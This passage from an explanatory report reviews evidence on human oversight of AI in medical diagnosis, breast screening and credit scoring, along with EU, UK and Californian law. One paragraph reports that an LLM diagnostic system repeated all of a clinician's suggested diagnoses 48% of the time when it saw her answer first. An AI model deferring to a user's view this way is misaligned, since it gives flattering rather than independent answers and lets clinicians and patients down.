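Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the effect of seeing the machine's answer first, using an AI that gradually failed. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half gave their own answer, saw the recommendation, and could then revise.

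The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then set its recommendations by hand to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last block they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Their answers were less accurate than the AI's in the first block. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the unaided answers of the group that answered first. Those unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the sounds hadn't become harder. Some participants abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

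Answering first gave no overall benefit. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52%, close to guessing, while the group that saw the AI first scored 65%, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The trial does not support the idea that answering first protects against a failing AI. It is also too weak to show that answering first does harm, since each group had only 24 people and the mismatched pictures may have affected the two groups differently.

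Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI was getting worse, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes. In the last block, a participant who noticed could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves.

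The best-known result in favour of the technique comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They gave 199 people online an everyday nutrition task, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some received it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

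The two results are compatible. Buçinca and her co-authors studied lay people who could judge a meal reasonably well if they stopped to think, so their main obstacle was probably a lack of effort. Listening to heart sounds is a specialised skill, and Schlicker's participants rated their own ability at 3 out of 5 on average. Making them answer first gave them an opinion of their own but no reason to prefer it to the machine's. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial without AI in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

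There are still good reasons to have doctors answer first. A hospital needs a record of their unaided answers to find out whether the machine's errors overlap with theirs. Regular unaided practice may also preserve their skill, though it takes some extra time.

### A trial in which advice helped

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which clinicians benefited from AI. Seventy clinicians worked through written diagnostic cases with a system built on a large language model. The clinician and the system each assessed the case, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. Clinicians scored about 85% when the system answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

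The most important difference from the heart-sound trial is probably that the advice was good. The system alone scored about 90%, well above the unaided clinicians, so even clinicians who followed it only some of the time could expect to improve. Its advice contained no planted errors, unlike the advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The summary may also have helped by drawing attention to disagreements, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal's study received only a probability and had to work out for themselves what it added. This trial can't separate the effect of the summary from that of better advice.

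It also doesn't show complementarity. The clinicians improved on their own performance, but they did not beat the system working alone.

The order of answering also affected the machine's answers. Amoei and colleagues report that in a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the system repeated all of the clinician's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. A clinician who answers first forms her view independently, but her answer may influence the machine's if the machine has access to it. A hospital can avoid this by hiding each answer until both are complete.

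### Deskilling in colonoscopy

All of these experiments measured doctors over a few hours or weeks, and most of the doctors had learned their work without AI. Years of relying on AI might change how well doctors work without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools that highlight suspicious areas on the screen seem to help. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials, which found that doctors detected more polyps with AI assistance than without it.

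Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it. The four centres in the study, all in Poland, introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the fall is real and the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

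This observational study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same period. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed, and workload or scheduling may have changed when the centres adopted the tool. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to a tool that pointed things out. That would do the same harm to patients in the short run but would be easier to reverse. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, and then tested all of them without it, could settle much of this.

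The loss of skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Patients still benefit if the tool is always on and finds more adenomas than the doctor has lost the ability to find, but the doctor becomes less able to catch its mistakes. The concern is greater for trainees, since people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skills needed to supervise it, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

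### What the experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, in medicine and many other fields, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. It did better than people alone, so AI usually helped the people who used it but did not produce complementarity.

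When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In decision tasks, where people choose among set options, as in most diagnosis, combinations did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing text, they did 0.19 better, but this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the measurements came from such tasks.

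The meta-analysis compares a person and machine working together with the better of the two alone, a standard that rises as the machine improves. It therefore doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. Suppose a machine's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the accuracy of the doctor using it rises from 78% to 85%. The doctor's shortfall grows from 2 points to 5, but more patients get the right diagnosis.

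Campagner and colleagues reanalyse seven clinical studies that help explain the split. In all seven, doctors answered first and then saw the machine's answer. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Doctor before advice | Machine alone | Doctor after advice | Wrong doctors who accepted right advice | Right doctors who resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
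| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Advice improved the doctors' accuracy in all seven studies, but made them more accurate than the machine in only three. In the other four, the machine was better from the start, and the doctors fell short of it mainly because they rejected its advice when it was right and they were wrong. This is the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages doctors from correcting it. That explanation fits their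 counts poorly, because in those four studies doctors who were right kept their answers at least 84% of the time when the machine's advice was wrong.

Much of the split may therefore come from how accurate the doctors were to begin with. Doctors who change few of their answers end up close to their starting accuracy, so a small improvement is enough to beat both the machine and their own unaided accuracy if they started above the machine, but not if they started well below it. In the ulcerative colitis study, for example, doctors were no readier to accept correct advice than those in the inflammation study, but they began ahead of the machine. The spinal X-ray doctors did much better because they accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice, although this was one of the smaller studies. Five of the seven studies used a simulated machine, and Campagner and colleagues do not present the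 set as a controlled test.

Newer models haven't clearly changed the average result. The experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors collected ran only to mid-2023, before most research on large language models in medicine. According to Amoei and colleagues, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that teams of doctors and such models did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone.

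If doctors can't reliably resolve disagreements with a machine, a hospital may do better to divide cases between the doctors and the machine. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should read each X-ray, given the cost of a radiologist's time. The best arrangement assigned most patients either to the machine alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Far more patients would have been assigned to radiologists with AI assistance if the radiologists had correctly combined the machine's predictions with their own evidence.

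## Breast-cancer screening where the machine decides which scans get two readers

Researchers have tested dividing cases between doctors and a machine on hundreds of thousands of women in breast screening. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* notes that double reading improves accuracy and keeps recalls low, but takes up a lot of radiologists' time during a shortage of radiologists. They spend nearly all of that time on healthy women, because screening finds cancer in only about 5 to 7 of every 1,000.

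A programme could avoid many of these readings by using a second radiologist only for scans that a machine rates as risky. This is a limited form of deferral, because the machine's rating determines whether one or two radiologists read a scan, but the radiologists still make the diagnosis.

### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

The main randomised evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

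A commercial system called Transpara scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. Each score should cover about a tenth of scans, so a 10 ranks a scan among the most suspicious but doesn't give the woman's probability of cancer. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The system also flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

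The radiologists could see the score, which rated how suspicious the scan was, from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. Radiologists therefore searched the image first without the marks.

A radiologist always made the final diagnostic decision, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the system rated as extra-high risk, so they didn't simply follow its flags. But nobody had to approve the system's choice of whether a scan got one reader or two.

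### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two readers, no AI (52,872 women) |
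|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Removing a second reader can't itself reveal more cancers, so the gain presumably came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists search high-risk scans harder and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. But the trial tested the scores, the marks and the sorting together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

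The extra cancers came with only seven more false positives. Readings fell by 44%, but radiologists' working time may not have fallen by the same amount, because some scans take much longer to read than others.

The interval-cancer result is weaker than some coverage suggested. Newsmax's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Detect More Breast Cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that women in the AI group did not have many more interval cancers, even though most had only one reader, but it does not show that they had fewer. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but this was a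 descriptive comparison of small numbers.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain part of this gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, and it raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Results from the next screening round would show more clearly how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

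Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* lists other limits. The trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. Only sixteen radiologists read the scans.

### Germany, where radiologists chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed scans of 461,818 women read by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each chose, scan by scan, whether to use viewing software with AI.

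The software, made by Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans clear, an alert highlighted the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts they saw, and these second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI raised detection by 17.6%, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, with a slightly lower recall rate. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had only about 8% more detected cancers per 1,000 women, and its recall rate was higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

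The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers hadn't expected this, so they changed their analysis to give the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it, judging by the tag and the radiologists who read them. Their checks support the result, but it could still be wrong if radiologists also chose their software for reasons the data did not capture. Random assignment protects MASAI from this problem.

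More than half of the estimated gain in cancer detection in PRAIM came from cancers confined to the milk ducts, and the rise in invasive cancers detected was small enough to be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, and the 2025 paper has no interval-cancer results to help assess the risk.

### When a case should go to a person

MASAI and PRAIM both used simple cut-offs on a score. The general principle of deferral is to compare what the machine and the person would each be expected to get wrong. A case should go to a person if

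M > P + r

where M is the expected loss if the machine decides, P is the expected loss if the person decides, and r is the cost of the review. An expected loss is the probability of each mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, use the same principle in a system that minimises prediction errors plus the fees for experts and for the information they receive.

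This example uses three scans, A, B and C, and invented numbers. A missed cancer adds 100 points to the loss, a needless recall adds 1, and a review adds 0.05. The machine can clear a scan or recall the woman, whichever has the lower expected loss. On scans like A and B, the radiologist misses 20% of cancers. She needlessly recalls 1% of healthy women with scans like A and 10% of those with scans like B, which look more worrying. She would recall every woman with a scan like C.

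| Scan | Probability of cancer | Machine's choice | M | P | P + r | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | Clear | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.064 | Machine |
| B | 1% | Recall | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Radiologist |
| C | 60% | Recall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Machine |

The radiologist would do slightly better than the machine on scan A, but not by enough to justify the cost of her time. On scans like B, she can avoid recalling most healthy women and still find most of the cancers. On scan C, she would make the same decision as the machine, so her review adds nothing.

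Dividing cases this way can make radiologists and AI more accurate together than either is alone, even when the AI is the less accurate of the two. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test on past German scans, using the approach that PRAIM later adopted. The AI alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. The average radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. When the AI handled the scans it was confident about and radiologists read the rest, together they found 89.8% and cleared 94.4%.

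### Bad calibration and overloaded readers

The rule works only if the machine's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that cancer is present in 1% of the scans given a 1% probability, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the machine gives scans like A a probability of 0.02% when the true probability is 0.2%. The real expected loss from clearing such a scan is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for sending it to the radiologist, so she should read it. But the machine calculates a loss of 0.02 and clears it. Among 100,000 such scans, 200 would show cancer instead of the expected 20, and the radiologist would have found 160 of those 200.

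A machine can make this mistake and still rank scans perfectly, because multiplying every probability by ten doesn't change their order. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold is in the right place. Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. When researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that its threshold needed resetting. Even in MASAI, only 7.2% of scans received a score of 10, instead of the intended 10%.

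An overloaded radiologist who rushes might miss half of the cancers in scans like B and needlessly recall 20% of the healthy women. Her expected loss would rise from 0.30 to 0.70, and the net benefit of her review would fall from 0.64 to 0.24. A programme with more risky scans than its staff can read carefully should rank them by M − P, the improvement a reader would make, and send only as many as the staff can manage.

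Deferral also leaves readers with a harder mix of scans. In PRAIM, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the rest. Based on those averages, removing the "normal" scans, which made up 59% of the AI group, would save only about 46% of reading time.

### Learning where people do better

A fixed threshold uses only the machine's score. Scan B is the only one of the three that is worth the radiologist's time, but a rule that sent her the scans with the least certain scores would choose scan C over it, because the machine gives C a 60% chance of cancer and B a 1% chance.

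Learned deferral is meant to avoid this mistake by training on people's past answers as well as the correct ones, so that the rule reflects where people do better than the machine. Madras and colleagues proposed an early version in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that in one test this version learned never to defer. The model fit its training examples almost perfectly, so the expert never seemed worth consulting, even though the model still made mistakes on new cases.

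Their own method treats "pass this to the expert" as one more answer the model can give. They tested it on pictures of 100 kinds of object, with simulated experts who were right 94% of the time on some kinds and guessed on the rest. It was about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a method based on confidence scores when the expert knew between 30 and 90 kinds, and about equal otherwise. The gain is modest, and real radiologists' strengths are less clearly divided than those of the simulated experts.

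CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, so a hospital could add it to a system bought from another company. It learns from past cases which of the AI's scores were less reliable than clinicians' judgements. Any rule learned this way can go out of date when staff change or readers alter their habits. It also needs human answers to learn from, and scans that no radiologist reads don't provide any.

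### Scans that nobody reads

Some researchers want to go further than MASAI and let the machine clear the lowest-risk scans by itself. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 proposal by Dembrower and colleagues for a "no radiologist" stream. They tested it on past Swedish scans and concluded that AI could perhaps halve radiologists' work.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot has since tested this in a prospective trial. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Both rose in ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

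PRAIM provides the best figures in favour of spending less radiologist time on scans the AI tags as "normal". In its AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans had that tag and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Accepted safety-net alerts led to one cancer for every 2.7 recalls. If both readers spent the average 39 seconds on each of the 154,891 tagged scans, the reading took about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists could spend that time on suspicious scans or on women waiting for a diagnosis.

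More careful reading might have found more than those 20 cancers. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software also rated as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but the tag may have made radiologists less careful, a form of automation bias.

A stronger objection is that nobody would notice quickly if the machine started to fail, because a missed cancer would come to light only when the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the scans the machine cleared, but at the rates in PRAIM, 10,000 of those scans would contain only one or two cancers that a radiologist would find. With so few, the audit could reveal a disastrous failure but would not detect a gradual decline in the machine's accuracy.

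MASAI can't show whether the lowest-risk scans could safely go without a human reader, because it compared one reader with two. Gommers, quoted by Newsmax, said the trial "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI". A planned British trial won't answer the question either, because it will test AI only as a substitute for the second reader. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that it will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites. The evidence is good enough to justify a randomised trial of clearing the lowest-risk scans unread, with interval cancers as the main outcome, but not yet to make the practice routine.

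### Who sets the threshold

If MASAI's designers had sent scans scoring 9 to two readers, as well as those scoring 10, roughly 5,000 more women in the AI group would have had a second reader. Sorting scans by machine therefore shifts human influence from the people who read them to the people over the loop, who choose the cut-off.

Their choice depends on values as well as accuracy. In the invented example, the machine clears scan A when a missed cancer is judged 100 times as bad as a needless recall. If only that judgement changes, to 500 times as bad, M rises to 0.10 and P + r to only 0.08, so the radiologist should read the scan.

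The choice of threshold also affects what studies find. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports that cancer detection hardly changed across studies in which AI sorted the scans, while recalls fell by 11%. It explains that each study set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. The steady detection rate was therefore partly the designers' choice, and they could have accepted more recalls to look for more cancers. Where AI replaced one of two readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest rises came in studies that counted a scan as positive if either the AI or the radiologist flagged it.

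In PRAIM, thresholds set using earlier German scans were meant to tag about 60% of scans as "normal" and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. Vara updated its software ten times during the study and changed its AI models three times. An update can move thousands of scans across a threshold even if the programme's officials don't change the threshold itself, so they need to check how many scans fall on each side after every new version.

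## Credit scores and the legal right to a human decision

In the breast-screening trials, a radiologist still made the diagnosis, even when software determined whether a second radiologist would read the scan. In consumer lending, it is sometimes unclear whether a person made the decision. A credit bureau's computer calculates an applicant's score, the bureau sends it to a bank, and a bank employee sends out the refusal. European law restricts fully automated decisions, so courts have had to determine who or what made the decision in such cases.

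### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have.

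A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

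The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article applies to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. SCHUFA's argument could have made the article useless for credit, because if the bank makes the decision and a bank employee takes part in it, neither company seems to be making a solely automated decision.

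The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the decision. The calculation was plainly automated, and it affected OQ significantly because of how banks used the score.

The judges also feared a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have such a duty but couldn't fulfil it, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

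The ruling therefore ties legal responsibility to something close to influence, with little regard for who signed the letter. The result also depends on the facts about each lender. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. The same score might be a decision at a bank that turns down nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only advice at a lender that weighs it against other evidence. A bureau may be unable to tell which kind of lender it is dealing with.

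A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is also weaker evidence of the score's influence than it seems. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 such applicants. If its loan officers would have refused 900 of them anyway, after reading about the same unpaid debts, the score changed only 70 outcomes. Such agreement without influence is common; the Dane County judge agreed with the risk score in about 70% of cases without seeing it. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding and didn't need to separate influence from agreement. To show that its staff really decide, a lender could hide the score in a random sample of files and compare the results with those for other files.

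### A right with exceptions

Article 22 gives people only a limited right to a human decision. The CJEU read it as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it, but there are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide for the same rights. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how bureaus produce them.

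Under these exceptions, a human reviews a refusal only if the applicant complains. By then the refusal has already taken effect, so no human is in the loop in this report's sense. The applicant also needs to know what to complain about.

The CJEU took up that problem in an Austrian case, which it summarised in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

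The judges held that the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a firm might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two years at her current address instead of one. She can then check and dispute the explanation, and the person who reviews her complaint has a specific question to answer.

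The ruling also limits the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

### Newer rules about the reviewer

Article 22 has little to offer on what a reviewer must be able to do. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further for the systems that it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The design must enable the person assigned to this work to

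- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 places a matching duty on the organisation using the system, which must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision, so a bank could comply with a person on the loop. The duties also concern what the overseer is able to do, so the developer may not be in breach if an overseer has all the necessary tools but doesn't use them.

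*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that human oversight under Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as errors of accuracy. This is difficult in hiring or lending, where people disagree about what outcome is fair. If a developer has built one definition of fairness into a lending tool, it is unclear whether the bank's overseer has to accept it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them a few days before they were due to start. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the stand-alone systems.

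Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The statute therefore covers the case of a person who only clicks "confirm", which EU law leaves mostly to courts and regulators. But the Act removes the general prohibition, except where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British lender can now refuse a loan automatically without fitting into one of the three exceptions, if it informs the applicant and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

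The California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), known as the No Robo Bosses Act, covers work rather than credit. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it applies when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss someone. A person must then corroborate the decision, using the information behind the output or other evidence such as personnel records and witness interviews. If they can't, or if they find the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output.

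In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even innocuous tools.

| Rule | When it applies | What people must do | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Decide, unless an exception applies; under an exception, be available to intervene | In force |
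| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk system, whether or not a person decides | Be able to understand, override and stop it | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the affected person asks | In force since February 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on an automated output to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output with evidence | Starts July 2027 |

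The Californian duty is the narrowest of the four but probably the easiest to check, because a reviewer who has corroborated a dismissal should be able to produce the records or interviews they used. Its weakness is that corroboration means finding support for the output. Most employees have something in their file that could support a dismissal, and a manager who looks for it will tend to find it. A better instruction would also tell reviewers to look for evidence that the output is wrong.

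### Green's objection and a reply

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, since they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and to know when to override it. As a result, Green argues, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms by making them seem safe, and they let agencies and vendors blame front-line workers when something goes wrong.

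Although Green wrote about governments, a bank has the same incentives. If an employee approves refusals all day, the bank can call its decisions human, and the credit bureau can say that the bank decided. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the research since then, finding that oversight is an important but unreliable safeguard and that policies requiring it often fail to prevent harm.

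Defenders can reply that the rules create a duty that outsiders can test. If a bank claims that its staff decide on loans, a regulator can ask for proof. The GDPR makes companies responsible for showing that they process personal data lawfully. A bank whose employees approve every refusal without reading the file is arguably making solely automated decisions, and so needs one of the exceptions. Without a legal duty, an applicant who suspected this would have nothing to enforce.

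The SCHUFA ruling supports the reply to some extent. The judges placed responsibility on the company that produced the score rather than on a nominal human decision-maker, which is the opposite of the blame-shifting that Green describes. But OQ waited more than five years after her complaint to the regulator for an answer on the law, and the court relied on a finding about banks in general, not on a test of the people who handled her application.

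The two sides are closer than they seem. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The reply relies on the same kind of evidence, usually collected later. They differ mainly over what happens when nobody collects it. In that case Green is right, because the duty lets the company describe its process in reassuring terms but requires very little of it. His objection also holds if well-trained reviewers with plenty of time still fail the test, since adding more reviewers won't help and the company has to fix or withdraw the algorithm.

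### Fair and unfair recommendations

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is directly relevant to Green's first step. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

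The applicants were 528 members of the public. To simulate doing a job, they added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money that they could keep or partly return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

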